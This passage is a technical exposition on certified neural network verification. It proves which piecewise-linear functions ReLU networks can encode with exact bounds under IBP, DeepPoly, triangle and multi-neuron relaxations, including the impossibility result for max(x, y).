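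Baader and colleagues state the result for networks without a separate linear term, $b + \sum_i \gamma_i\, \rho(\pm_i(x - x_i))$ with all $\gamma_i > 0$. For a convex function with $n$ linear pieces, only one such network has exact DeepPoly-0 bounds. It uses $n - 1$ ReLUs if the function has a flat piece and $n$ otherwise. The extra ReLU is usually the second one at the minimum. For a monotone function without a flat piece, it sits at one end of the domain, where it is always active and replaces the missing linear term. In a poster, Baader and colleagues add that the network is unique among those with the fewest neurons. Without that condition, uniqueness would fail because $\rho(x)$ can always be written as $\tfrac12\rho(x) + \tfrac12\rho(x)$.

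### Why the triangle accepts every choice of signs

The triangle column in the table is 0 throughout. Baader and colleagues derive this from a lemma about convex hulls. For a convex function $f$ on $[l, u]$, let $C_f$ be the chord from $(l, f(l))$ to $(u, f(u))$. The convex hull of the graph is the region between the function and its chord:

$$\mathcal{H}_f = \{(x, y) : l \le x \le u,\; f(x) \le y \le C_f(x)\}.$$

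**Lemma.** If $f$ and $g$ are convex functions of one variable, then $\mathcal{H}_f + \mathcal{H}_g = \mathcal{H}_{f+g}$, where the sum adds heights at the same $x$.

To prove it, fix $x$. The heights in the two hulls are the intervals $[f(x), C_f(x)]$ and $[g(x), C_g(x)]$, and adding them gives

$$[\,f(x) + g(x),\; C_f(x) + C_g(x)\,].$$

The sum $C_f + C_g$ is a straight line that equals $f + g$ at $l$ and $u$, so it is the chord $C_{f+g}$. Since $f + g$ is convex, the interval is exactly the slice of $\mathcal{H}_{f+g}$ at $x$.

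The triangle relaxation replaces the graph of each ReLU with its convex hull and lets the ReLU outputs vary independently once $x$ is fixed. The network $h$ is a sum of a linear function and ReLUs with positive weights, each convex in $x$, so by the lemma the possible outputs fill exactly the convex hull of the graph of $f$. The bounds are therefore exact whether each ReLU is active to the left or to the right of its breakpoint. No convex relaxation could return a smaller region for this function.

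The lemma needs both functions to be convex, so it doesn't cover the toy network $\rho(x) - \rho(x)$, whose second term is concave. The proof also relies on having one variable, because two endpoints determine the upper boundary of the hull only over an interval.

With $n - 1$ kinks, the triangle relaxation thus accepts all $2^{n-1}$ choices of signs, which is more than a million for 20 kinks, while DeepPoly-0 accepts at most one. The thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* lists this flexibility as a benefit of tighter relaxations, alongside the ability to encode more functions. All of these networks compute the same function, though, and the gap depends on fixing DeepPoly's lower slope in advance. A verifier that optimises the slope $\lambda$ for each neuron closes it. For the network in which all ReLUs open to the right, the lower bound is

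$$-1 - 2x + \lambda_1 (x+1) + 2\lambda_2 x + 2\lambda_3 (x-1),$$

and the slopes $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = \tfrac12$ and $\lambda_3 = 0$ make it 0 for every $x$. In general, one gives each ReLU the line that touches it at the minimum of $f$ on the box, and if there is a kink at the minimum, an intermediate slope there makes the total flat. Choosing only between 0 and 1 is not enough: for this network, the best of the eight combinations gives $-1$.

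### Exchanging the two versions of DeepPoly

DeepPoly-1, whose lower line is $\rho(v) \ge v$, is loose even on a single ReLU, but the same function has another network, $v + \rho(-v)$. For $v \in [l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, DeepPoly-1 bounds its second term by

$$-v \;\le\; \rho(-v) \;\le\; \frac{-l}{u-l}\,(u - v),$$

and adding $v$ to all three parts gives

$$0 \;\le\; v + \rho(-v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v - l).$$

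These are the bounds that DeepPoly-0 gives for $\rho(v)$. Conversely, DeepPoly-0 gives the same bounds for $v + \rho(-v)$ as DeepPoly-1 gives for $\rho(v)$. The two methods agree for stable neurons.

One can make this replacement at every neuron of a deep network, using skip connections to carry $v$ past the ReLU. Each neuron keeps the same linear bounds, so the next layer has the same input ranges and the output bounds don't change. Baader and colleagues conclude that DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 allow exact bounds for the same class of functions. The argument holds for any number of inputs.

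In the table of eight networks, flipping all three directions turns the DeepPoly-0 bound into the DeepPoly-1 bound, so one column is the other read from bottom to top. Applied to the network with exact DeepPoly-0 bounds, the exchange gives

$$h(x) = x - 3 + \rho(x+1) + \rho(x) + \rho(-x) + 2\rho(1-x).$$

The ReLUs at $-1$ and $1$ now open towards the minimum, which is the right direction for DeepPoly-1.

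### Functions that are neither convex nor monotone

The monotone networks with exact interval bounds also work for DeepPoly-0 and the triangle, and the exchange covers DeepPoly-1. Baader and colleagues summarise the results in a table that shows whether every function in a class has a network with exact bounds on every box:

| Relaxation | All piecewise-linear | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
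|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One variable** | | | | |
| IBP | no | yes | no | yes |
| DeepPoly-0 | open | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepPoly-1 | open | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | open | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Several variables** | | | | |
| Triangle | no | no | no | no |

No later paper seems to have filled in the three open entries. Mao and colleagues remark that single-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds only for functions of one variable, but they cite the earlier paper for this and prove nothing new about which of those functions qualify.

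All three answers are in fact yes, and the proof needs only the monotone functions, the absolute value and two observations.

If $f$ and $g$ are functions of one variable whose networks get exact bounds on every box, then the network for $g(f(x))$ does too. The relaxation confines $f(x)$ to its true range. Since $f$ is continuous, it takes every value in that range, so the exact bounds for $g$ on the range are also exact for $g(f(x))$. DeepPoly needs a further argument because it substitutes backwards through $f$. When it reaches $f$, it has a linear function of $f(x)$, whose extremes lie at the ends of the range of $f$, and DeepPoly bounds both ends exactly.

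Second, the bounds for a sum are never looser than the sum of the separate bounds. If each term has exact bounds, and every box contains an input that minimizes all the terms over that box and an input that maximizes them all, then the sum also has exact bounds.

Let $f$ be any piecewise-linear function on an interval. The values of $f$ where it turns around and at the two ends of the interval divide its range into horizontal slices. Let $s_k(x)$ be the fraction of slice $k$ that lies below $f(x)$. Then $f$ is its minimum plus the sum of the $s_k$, each multiplied by the height of its slice. Every $s_k$ is a non-decreasing function of the value $f(x)$, so they are all smallest where $f$ is smallest and largest where $f$ is largest. By the observation about sums, it is enough to find an exact network for each $s_k$.

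A slice can only turn around at 0 or 1, because $f$ has no turning points at heights strictly inside it. It therefore swings all the way up and all the way down, possibly with pauses. Let $T$ be the triangle wave, which is 0 at even integers, 1 at odd integers and linear in between. Then $s_k(x) = T(\psi_k(x))$, where $\psi_k$ is a non-decreasing function that counts the swings so far and stays constant during pauses. The monotone function $\psi_k$ has an exact network. The wave is a chain of absolute values, each of which folds its input range in half. On $[0, 4]$, for example,

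$$T(t) = 1 - \big|\,|t - 2| - 1\,\big|,$$

and one more fold, $|t - 4|$, extends it to $[0, 8]$. DeepPoly-0 and the triangle bound each absolute value exactly, so by the observation about composition they bound each slice exactly. The exchange then gives the result for DeepPoly-1.

Take the function that rises from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, falls to $(3, 1)$ and rises again to $(5, 3)$. The obvious network for it is $x - 2\rho(x-2) + 2\rho(x-3)$. On $[1, 4]$ the true range is $[1, 2]$, but the triangle relaxation returns $[1/3, 8/3]$. Cutting at heights 1 and 2 gives three slices:

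$$f(x) = \varphi_{0,1,1}(x) + T\big(\varphi_{1,4,3}(x)\big) + \varphi_{4,5,1}(x),$$

where $\varphi_{a,b,\beta}$ is the step from $a$ to $b$ of height $\beta$ used earlier for monotone functions. On $[1, 4]$ the first step is constantly 1, the last is constantly 0 and the middle term has the exact bounds $[0, 1]$, so the total is $[1, 2]$.

These networks are reasonably small. A function with $n$ linear pieces and $K$ turning points needs at most $K + 1$ slices, each with up to $n$ steps and a number of folds that grows logarithmically with $K$. The construction doesn't work for IBP, because IBP can't exactly bound any network that computes the absolute value.

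With only one hidden layer, the triangle relaxation cannot bound even a single step exactly. Any one-hidden-layer network for the step $\varphi_{0,1,1}$ equals $P - Q$, where $P$ is the sum of the linear term and the ReLUs with positive weights, and $Q$ is the rest with its sign reversed. Both are convex, and $P$ has a kink at 0 because the step bends upwards there. On $[-1, 2]$, the relaxation's upper bound at $x = 1$ is the chord of $P$ minus $Q(1)$. The chord lies strictly above $P(1)$, so the bound exceeds the true maximum of 1. A multi-neuron relaxation that treats the whole layer jointly needs only one hidden layer to bound any function of one variable exactly.

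## Why no single-neuron relaxation bounds the maximum exactly

Any piecewise-linear function of one variable can be represented by a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly on every box. With two variables, no such network exists even for a function as simple as the maximum.

**Theorem.** No finite ReLU network that encodes $\max(x, y)$ has exact triangle bounds on every box.

Baader and colleagues proved this for networks of any depth and width, with or without skip connections. The domain only has to contain a stretch of the diagonal $x = y$ in its interior, since the maximum is linear elsewhere. The difficulty comes entirely from the bounds, since $y + \rho(x - y)$ computes the maximum with one ReLU. More generally, *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent proof that two hidden layers are enough to compute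 every piecewise-linear function of any number of variables.

### One ReLU on a square

Write $z = x - y$ and take the network $y + \rho(z)$ on $[0, 1]^2$. There $z$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$, so the chord above the ReLU is $(z + 1)/2$, and

$$y + \rho(z) \;\le\; y + \frac{x - y + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x + y + 1}{2}.$$

The right-hand side reaches $3/2$ at $x = y = 1$, but the true maximum is 1. The lower bound is exact because the triangle's two lower lines give $y + \max(0, z)$, which is the function itself.

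At the point that gives the bound, both inputs are 1 and the ReLU outputs $1/2$ instead of 0. The triangle allows this output because it is the average of two correct outputs, 1 at $(1, 0)$ and 0 at $(0, 1)$. At the midpoint of these inputs, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, an output of $1/2$ is harmless because it brings the total only to 1. But the constraints on the ReLU depend on $x$ and $y$ only through $z$, which is 0 at both $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(1, 1)$. The triangle therefore has to allow the same output at $(1, 1)$, where $y$ is larger by $1/2$.

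Shrinking the box doesn't help. On a square of half-width $h$ centred at $(c, c)$, $z$ ranges over $[-2h, 2h]$, the chord is $(z + 2h)/2$, and the upper bound is

$$\max\Big(\frac{x + y}{2} + h\Big) = c + 2h.$$

The true maximum is $c + h$, so the excess is $h$. The excess goes to zero as the square shrinks to a point, but the returned interval is always 50% wider than the true one.

| Box | True range | Triangle bounds for $y + \rho(x - y)$ |
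|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1] \times [0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 3/2]$ |
| $[1/4, 3/4] \times [1/4, 3/4]$ | $[1/4, 3/4]$ | $[1/4, 1]$ |
| $[0, 1] \times [0, 1/2]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 7/6]$ |
| $[1/2, 1] \times [0, 1/2]$ | $[1/2, 1]$ | $[1/2, 1]$ |

In the last row, $x$ is never smaller than $y$, so the ReLU is stable. For this network, the triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds on any box whose interior meets the diagonal.

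### Zooming in on the diagonal

The proof shows that no network for the maximum can avoid this problem, because every such network somewhere behaves like $y + \rho(x - y)$ or worse.

In any network that encodes the maximum, the input to each neuron is a piecewise-linear function of $x$ and $y$, so finitely many lines contain all the points where some neuron's input changes slope or sign. Each of these lines either is the diagonal or meets it in at most one point, so all but finitely many points on the diagonal lie on none of the other lines. Let $p$ be one such point.

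Each neuron behaves in one of three ways near $p$. If its input is positive at $p$, the neuron is active throughout some neighbourhood of $p$, and if its input is negative, it outputs 0 throughout some neighbourhood. If its input is 0 at $p$, the input must be 0 along the diagonal near $p$, since otherwise a line where it changes sign would cross the diagonal at $p$. Such an input is a multiple of $z$ on each side of the diagonal, so it has the form $\gamma z + \alpha\rho(z)$ near $p$.

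The bounds computed by the relaxation must show which neurons are stable. On a small enough box around $p$, they do this for every neuron whose input at $p is nonzero, because they depend continuously on the box and become exact when it shrinks to a point. A neuron whose input at $p$ is 0 may count as unstable even if it never switches. For example, a neuron with input $\rho(z) - \rho(z)$ always outputs 0, but the triangle relaxation allows its input to be positive or negative.

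### A standard form

On such a small box, the stable neurons drop out. An active one passes its input on unchanged, so the next layer's weights can absorb it, and an inactive one contributes nothing. Baader and colleagues write what remains as

$$h^i = h_L^{i-1} + W_i\,\rho\big(h_R^{i-1}\big), \qquad h^0 = b + W_0 \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix},$$

where $h_L^{i-1}$ and $h_R^{i-1}$ are networks with one layer fewer. All the remaining ReLUs have inputs that vanish on the diagonal.

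As an example, consider

$$\max(x, y) = \tfrac12\big(\rho(x+y) - \rho(-x-y) + \rho(x-y) + \rho(y-x)\big).$$

Its neurons change sign on the lines $x = y$ and $x + y = 0$, so every diagonal point except the origin can serve as $p$. Near $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ the first neuron is active and the second inactive, which leaves

$$\tfrac12(x + y) + \tfrac12\rho(z) + \tfrac12\rho(-z).$$

### Two replacement lemmas

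The next step removes the remaining layers without loosening the bounds. A network $h'$ can replace $h$ if both compute the same function and, on every box, any input-output pair that the triangle relaxation allows for $h'$ is one it also allows for $h$.

**Lemma (sums).** The network $\sum_i a_i\,\rho(w_i z)$ can be replaced by $\gamma z + \alpha\rho(z)$, where

$$\gamma = \sum_{w_i < 0} a_i w_i, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{w_i > 0} a_i w_i - \gamma.$$

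**Lemma (nesting).** The network $\rho\big(\gamma z + \alpha\rho(z)\big)$ can be replaced by $\gamma' z + \alpha'\rho(z)$, where

$$\gamma' = -\rho(-\gamma), \qquad \alpha' = \rho(\alpha + \gamma) - \gamma'.$$

In both lemmas, the two networks have a kink only at $z = 0$, so they are equal if their values match at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. In the nesting lemma, both networks equal $\rho(-\gamma)$ at $-1$, $0$ at $0$ and $\rho(\alpha + \gamma)$ at $1$.

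The bounds can't get looser because the replacement has the smallest possible relaxation. The triangle is the convex hull of the graph of $\rho(z)$. Multiplying by $\alpha$ and adding $\gamma z$ turns it into the convex hull of the graph of $\gamma z + \alpha\rho(z)$. The original network computes the same function, so any convex set the triangle relaxation gives for it must contain that graph and therefore its convex hull.

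The toy network $\rho(z) - \rho(z)$ is the simplest case of the first lemma. Here $\gamma = 0$ and $\alpha = 1 - 1 = 0$, so the replacement is the constant 0, and the bounds on $[-1, 1]$ improve from $[-1/2, 1/2]$ to $[0, 0]$.

### Collapsing the network

Now work from the input towards the output. Suppose that every remaining neuron in the earlier layers already has the form $\gamma z + \alpha\rho(z)$. The input to a neuron in the next layer is a linear combination of these plus an affine function of $x$ and $y$. Since the input and all the earlier outputs vanish on the diagonal, so does the affine function, which makes it a multiple of $z$. The neuron therefore computes $\rho(\gamma z + \alpha\rho(z))$ for some $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and the nesting lemma removes the outer ReLU. Once all layers are gone, the network has become

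$$b + w_x x + w_y y + \alpha\,\rho(x - y).$$

All the replaced neurons should share a single copy of $\rho(z)$. If each had its own, the copies could vary independently, as they do in the toy network, and the bounds might be looser than the original bounds. With one copy, the outputs of a whole layer fill exactly the convex hull of their joint graph, so the argument for the lemmas applies to the whole layer.

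A deeper network for the maximum shows both lemmas at work:

$$y + \rho\big(2\rho(z) - z\big) - \rho(-z).$$

The nested ReLU computes $|z|$, and subtracting $\rho(-z)$ leaves $\rho(z)$. On $[0, 1]^2$, the triangle relaxation gives the network bounds $[-1/2, 2]$. The nesting lemma, with $\gamma = -1$ and $\alpha = 2$, rewrites the nested ReLU as $-z + 2\rho(z)$, and the sum lemma rewrites $\rho(-z)$ as $-z + \rho(z)$. Their difference is $\rho(z)$, so the collapsed network is $y + \rho(z)$, with bounds $[0, 3/2]$. The lower bound is now exact, but the upper bound still exceeds the true maximum of 1, by half as much as before.

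### Why the last form fails

The collapsed network still equals the maximum near $p$, and this determines its coefficients. Where $x < y$, the ReLU is 0 and the network must return $y$, so $b = 0$, $w_x = 0$ and $w_y = 1$. Where $x > y$, the network returns $y + \alpha(x - y)$, which must equal $x$, so $\alpha = 1$. The collapsed network is therefore $y + \rho(x - y)$, whatever the original network was.

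On a square of half-width $h$ around $p$, the upper bound for this network is too high by $h$. Collapsing never loosened the bounds, so the upper bound for the original network is too high by at least $h$. This proves the theorem and also shows that every network that encodes the maximum has bounds at least 50% too wide on all sufficiently small squares around almost every point of the diagonal. On those squares, no such network gives tighter bounds than the one with a single ReLU.

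### Which relaxations the theorem covers

No single-neuron relaxation is tighter than the triangle, so the theorem holds for every such relaxation, including IBP and DeepPoly with any choice of slopes. The thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* states the result in this general form.

The theorem does not cover the method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which takes the hull over all the values that feed into a neuron, here $x$ and $y$. On $[0, 1]^2$ their formula gives the extra constraint $\rho(x - y) \le 1 - y$, which brings the upper bound on $y + \rho(x - y)$ down to 1. The constraint depends on $y$ itself and not only on $z$, so the proof no longer applies. (Relaxations that treat a whole layer jointly also bound this network exactly.)

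### Which functions it rules out

The maximum is convex, and it is monotone, meaning that increasing an input never lowers the output. So single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for all convex, monotone piecewise-linear functions of two variables. The same is true for more variables, because a function may depend on only two of them. If a network for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with ten inputs had exact bounds on every box, fixing the other eight inputs would give a two-input network with exact bounds on every box, contradicting the theorem.

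Single-neuron relaxations can bound some functions of several variables exactly on every box, so Mao and colleagues' remark that these relaxations are limited to one variable is too strong. For example, they bound the network $\rho(x + y)$ exactly, because they compute the exact range of $x + y$ over a box and the ReLU maps the endpoints of that range to the endpoints of the output range.

The proof itself shows where the line runs, at least in part, because it works at any crease of any piecewise-linear function. Suppose the gradient is $a$ on one side of a crease and $b$ on the other, and the function is convex there. Near a typical point of the crease, every network collapses to an affine function plus a multiple of one ReLU. On a small box around that point with half-widths $h_i$, the true maximum and the triangle's upper bound for the collapsed network exceed the value at the centre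 by

$$\max\Big(\sum_i h_i |a_i|,\; \sum_i h_i |b_i|\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i h_i \max\big(|a_i|, |b_i|\big).$$

These are equal for all small boxes only if one gradient is at least as large in absolute value as the other in every coordinate. For a concave crease, the lower bound gives the same condition.

| Function | Gradients at the crease | One at least as large in every coordinate? |
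|---|---|---|
| $\max(x, y)$ | $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ | no |
| $\rho(x + y)$ | $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ | yes |
| $x + \lvert y \rvert$ | $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ | yes |
| $\max(2x,\, x + 2y)$ | $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ | no |

With one variable, one of the two slopes is always at least as large as the other in absolute value, which fits the positive result for that case. With several variables, the condition is necessary, but this argument doesn't show that it is sufficient.

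### Regions that are not boxes

Verifiers also use regions defined by other distances, such as the discs of the Euclidean norm. Baader and colleagues compute the bound for $y + \rho(x - y)$ on the $\ell_p$ ball of radius $1/2$ around $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the set of inputs within that distance in the $\ell_p$ norm. The true maximum is 1 for every $p$, while the triangle returns

$$\frac{1 + 2^{\,1 - 1/p}}{2}.$$

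This is $3/2$ for the square ($p = \infty$), about 1.21 for the disc ($p = 2$) and exactly 1 for $p = 1$, where the ball is a diamond. The theorem is also stated for $p = 1$, but its proof for that case uses a maximum rotated by 45 degrees, which in suitable units is the function $x + |y|$. For the ordinary maximum, the triangle bounds on $y + \rho(x - y)$ are exact on every diamond, wherever its centre lies.

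Single-neuron relaxations can bound $\max(x, y)$ exactly on diamonds but not on boxes, and $x + |y|$ exactly on boxes but not on diamonds. On a box, $x$ and $|y|$ can reach their largest values together, so adding their separate upper bounds gives the exact maximum of $x + |y|$. On a diamond they can't, so the sum is too large.

### Two corners are enough

The exact range of a monotone function on a box takes two evaluations. If $f$ never decreases when an input grows, its minimum on $[l_1, u_1] \times [l_2, u_2]$ is $f(l_1, l_2)$ and its maximum is $f(u_1, u_2)$. For the maximum function on $[0, 1]^2$, these values are 0 and 1. Baader and colleagues therefore call the exact analysis trivial and find the relaxations' failure more surprising. The failure comes from bounding each ReLU separately, so the hardness results for verification in general don't explain it.

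A verifier can use the shortcut only if the network is known to be monotone. This is easiest to establish when all the weights are non-negative. Every neuron is then smallest at the lower corner and largest at the upper one, so even IBP is exact on every box. By the theorem, no such network encodes the maximum. The encoding $y + \rho(x - y)$, for instance, gives $y$ weight $-1$ inside the ReLU and is non-decreasing in $y$ only because of the $y$ term outside.

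Bakaev and colleagues prove a stronger result. On the unit square, the average error of any network with non-negative weights in approximating the maximum stays above a fixed positive constant, however large the network is. This is because increasing an input of such a network can only switch neurons on, so its slopes never fall as the inputs grow. But moving from $(0.5, 0.4)$ to $(0.6, 0.9)$ increases both inputs and lowers the maximum's slope in $x$ from 1 to 0.

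### Single boxes and approximate bounds

The theorem concerns a single network that must have exact bounds on every box. On the box $[0, 1]^2$ alone, clipping the output of $y + \rho(x - y)$ at 1 makes the bounds exact, as it did for $|x|$ on $[-1, 1]$.

The theorem also leaves approximate bounds open. By the universal approximation theorem for intervals, for every $\delta > 0$ there is a network $n$ that stays within $\delta$ of the maximum and whose interval bounds miss the true range by at most $\delta$ on every box in $[0, 1]^2$. A small addition makes the encoding exact. Let $\operatorname{clip}_\delta$ cut off values below $-\delta$ and above $\delta$, which takes two ReLUs, and let $m(x, y) = y + \rho(x - y)$. Then

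$$n(x, y) + \operatorname{clip}_\delta\big(m(x, y) - n(x, y)\big)$$

equals the maximum everywhere on the unit square, because the difference never reaches the clipping levels. On any box, the clipped term adds at most $\delta$ to either end of the bounds for $n$, so the total error is at most $2\delta$, for IBP and so also for the triangle.

This is consistent with the excess of at least $h$ on small squares, because how small the squares must be depends on the network. In this network, their half-width is at most $2\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ requires a larger network and confines the failure to smaller squares, but the bounds on those squares are still at least 50% too wide.

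## Bounding all the neurons of a layer together

On $[0, 1]^2$, the triangle relaxation gives the network $y + \rho(x - y)$ an upper bound of $3/2$, because it bounds the ReLU using $x - y$ alone. The best layerwise relaxation, $\mathcal{P}_1$, takes the convex hull of a whole ReLU layer. If $y$ also passes through that layer, $\mathcal{P}_1$ preserves the relationship between $y$ and the ReLU's output and gives the true maximum, 1, as its upper bound. $\mathcal{P}_1$ is exact for every network with one hidden layer, on every convex region of inputs.

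### Why one hidden layer is always exact

Let $f(x) = c \cdot \rho(Wx + b) + e$, and let $X$ be a convex polytope of inputs. The affine step maps $X$ exactly onto another convex polytope, which contains the possible inputs $v$ of the ReLU layer. $\mathcal{P}_1$ then allows every pair $(v, r)$ in the convex hull of the true pairs $(v, \rho(v))$. Each allowed pair is an average of true pairs, with non-negative weights $t_i$ that add up to 1. Since the output is linear in $r$,

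$$c \cdot r + e \;=\; \sum_i t_i \,\big(c \cdot \rho(v_i) + e\big).$$

Every bracket on the right is a value of $f$ on $X$, so their average lies between the minimum and maximum of $f$ on $X$. The hull contains many points that no input produces, but a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set and on its convex hull.

The argument works for any weights, so the network needs no special design, but the output must depend only on the layer's variables. If $y$ bypasses the layer, as in $y + \rho(x - y)$, the layer has a single neuron with input $x - y$. Its hull is the ordinary triangle, and the upper bound is again $3/2$. Passing $y$ through the layer as $\rho(y) - \rho(-y)$, or as $\rho(y)$ if $y$ is never negative, avoids this.

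Since verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer, this exactness also means that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds unless P = NP.

### Every function of one variable

The earlier network for convex functions, with one ReLU for each kink, encodes any piecewise-linear function of one variable if the slope changes may also be negative. With kinks $x_i$ and slopes $\alpha_i$ as before, and all ReLUs opening to the right, it is

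$$f(x) = f(x_0) + \alpha_0\, \rho(x - x_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (\alpha_i - \alpha_{i-1})\, \rho(x - x_i).$$

The first ReLU is always active on the domain and carries the linear term through the layer. By the argument above, $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds this network exactly on every box. This is how Baader and colleagues prove that a relaxation of the whole layer can handle all piecewise-linear functions of one variable. (They keep the first term linear and outside the layer. With one variable this does no harm, since $x$ is a linear function of any neuron's input $x - x_i$.)

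Take the hat function, which is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$, falls back to 0 at $x = 2$ and stays there. On $[-1, 3]$ the formula gives

$$f(x) = \rho(x) - 2\rho(x - 1) + \rho(x - 2),$$

where the first term of the general formula vanishes because the initial slope is 0.

| Box | True range, also the $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds | Triangle | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 3]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[-4, 4]$ |
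| $[1/2, 5/2]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1/4, 9/8]$ | $[-5/2, 3]$ |
| $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |

The triangle relaxation reaches its upper bound of 2 on $[-1, 3]$ at $x = 1$, with neuron values $(3/2, 0, 1/2)$. The first and third values are averages of those neurons' outputs at $x = -1$ and $x = 3$, while the second is the true output at $x = 1$. A joint relaxation has to average all three neurons over the same inputs. The layer outputs $(0, 0, 0)$ at $x = -1$ and $(3, 2, 1)$ at $x = 3$, so the average is $(3/2, 1, 1/2)$. With these values, the network returns $3/2 - 2 + 1/2 = 0$.

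With one input variable, the hull is also easy to compute. As $x$ moves through a box, the layer's outputs move along straight segments between the kinks, so the outputs at the kinks and at the two ends of the box determine the hull. Evaluating $f$ at these points gives the $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds.

The triangle relaxation also bounds the hat function exactly on a deeper network, such as $\rho(1 - |x - 1|)$ with the absolute value written as two ReLUs. So for functions of one variable, bounding the layer jointly allows a shallower network but does not enlarge the class of functions that can be bounded exactly.

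### The maximum of two numbers

With two variables, joint bounds enlarge the class, since no single-neuron relaxation can bound any network for $\max(x, y)$ exactly on every box. Mao and colleagues analyze the network $y + \rho(x - y)$ on $[0, 1]^2$. Its hidden layer has inputs $a = x - y$ and $b = y$ and outputs $c = \rho(a)$ and $d = \rho(b)$. The second neuron is stable because $y$ is never negative, so $d = b$, and the network returns $c + d$.

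The possible pairs $(a, b)$ fill a parallelogram with $0 \le b \le 1$ and $-b \le a \le 1 - b$. Over this parallelogram, four inequalities describe the convex hull of the triples $(a, b, c)$:

| Constraint on the unstable neuron | In terms of $x$ and $y$ | At $x = y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c \ge 0$ | $c \ge 0$ | $c \ge 0$ |
| $c \ge a$ | $c \ge x - y$ | $c \ge 0$ |
| $c \le a + b$ | $c \le x$ | $c \le 1$ |
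| $c \le 1 - b$ | $c \le 1 - y$ | $c \le 0$ |

The two upper limits hold because $c$ is either 0 or $x - y$, and neither value exceeds $x$ or $1 - y$ on the unit square. The last constraint, which the method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also finds, gives the exact upper bound at once:

$$c + d \;\le\; (1 - b) + b \;=\; 1.$$

The lower bound of 0 follows from $c \ge 0$ and $d \ge 0$.

Averaging the two upper limits gives $c \le (a + 1)/2$, which is the triangle's chord. $b$ cancels in the average, and no upper bound on $c$ that depends only on $a$ can be tighter. At $x = y = 1$, the joint relaxation requires $c \le 0$, the smaller of the two limits, while the triangle allows $c$ up to their average, $1/2$.

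### Why grouping unstable neurons gains nothing here

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced k-ReLU, a method that bounds up to $k$ ReLUs of a layer jointly. It groups only unstable neurons; a stable neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. The network for the maximum has one unstable neuron on $[0, 1]^2$, so the group contains only $a$ and $c$, whose hull is the triangle, and k-ReLU returns $3/2$ for every $k$. The group leaves out the useful information, which is the relation between $a$ and the stable neuron's input.

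As a result, shrinking the input box can loosen the bound. In the network $\rho(x - y) + \rho(y) - \rho(-y)$, all three neurons are unstable on $[-1, 1]^2$. With $k = 3$ and the full hull of the group, k-ReLU is exact and returns an upper bound of 1. On the smaller box $[0, 1]^2$, two of the neurons become stable and drop out of the group, and the upper bound rises to $3/2$.

Mao and colleagues therefore define a stronger relaxation, $\mathcal{M}_k$. In each layer, it takes the convex hull of up to $k$ ReLU outputs jointly with the inputs of all the layer's neurons, stable or not. It uses the triangle relaxation for the remaining neurons. For the maximum of two numbers, $\mathcal{M}_1$ is enough, since the four constraints involve only one ReLU output.

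### The maximum of many numbers

For $d$ inputs, the network can keep a running maximum. Let $u_1 = x_1$ and

$$u_{i+1} = \max(u_i, x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1} + \rho(u_i - x_{i+1}).$$

Each step uses one hidden layer with one unstable neuron, and stable neurons pass the remaining inputs through. On $[0, 1]^d$ the stable neurons need no adjustment. On another domain, one first subtracts the domain's lower corner from the inputs and adds it back where needed.

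$\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds this network exactly on every box in the domain, and so does $\mathcal{M}_1$. Suppose the relaxation has confined $u_i$ to its true range $[L, U]$, and let the new input range over $[l, u]$. The next layer is a one-hidden-layer network in $u_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, so the relaxation allows no value outside the range of the maximum over the rectangle $[L, U] \times [l, u]$. That range is

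$$[\max(L, l),\; \max(U, u)].$$

It is also the true range of $u_{i+1}$, because on a box the new input can take any of its values regardless of the earlier inputs, so $u_i = L$ and $x_{i+1} = l$ can occur together. Repeating the step for each new input proves the claim.

Mao and colleagues note that every layer maps the box $[0, 1]^d$ to a convex set. This fails on other boxes, but the bounds stay exact. On $[0, 1] \times [0, 2]$, for instance, the pairs $(c, d)$ fill the triangle with corners $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, plus the segment from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$. The convex hull adds points that no input produces, such as $(1/2, 1)$. But the next layer uses only the sum $c + d$, and actual inputs also produce the sum at that point, $3/2$.

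For regions that are not boxes, $x_{i+1}$ may depend on the earlier inputs, but $\mathcal{P}_1$ is still exact for this network. The upper bound is exact because the largest value of the maximum of two numbers is the larger of their separate largest values, whether or not the numbers depend on each other. The lower bound is exact because the maximum is convex. Averaging the layer's true outputs therefore gives a running maximum at least as large as the one at the averaged input, which also lies in the region, so no relaxed output can fall below the true minimum.

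The triangle gets worse with every layer of the same network. If its upper bound for the running maximum on $[0, 1]^d$ is $U$, the next layer's chord raises the bound to

$$U + \frac{1}{U + 1}.$$

Starting from 1, this gives $1.5$ for two inputs, $1.9$ for three and about $3.8$ for ten. The value grows roughly like $\sqrt{2d}$ for $d$ inputs, while the true maximum is always 1.

### Creases that end

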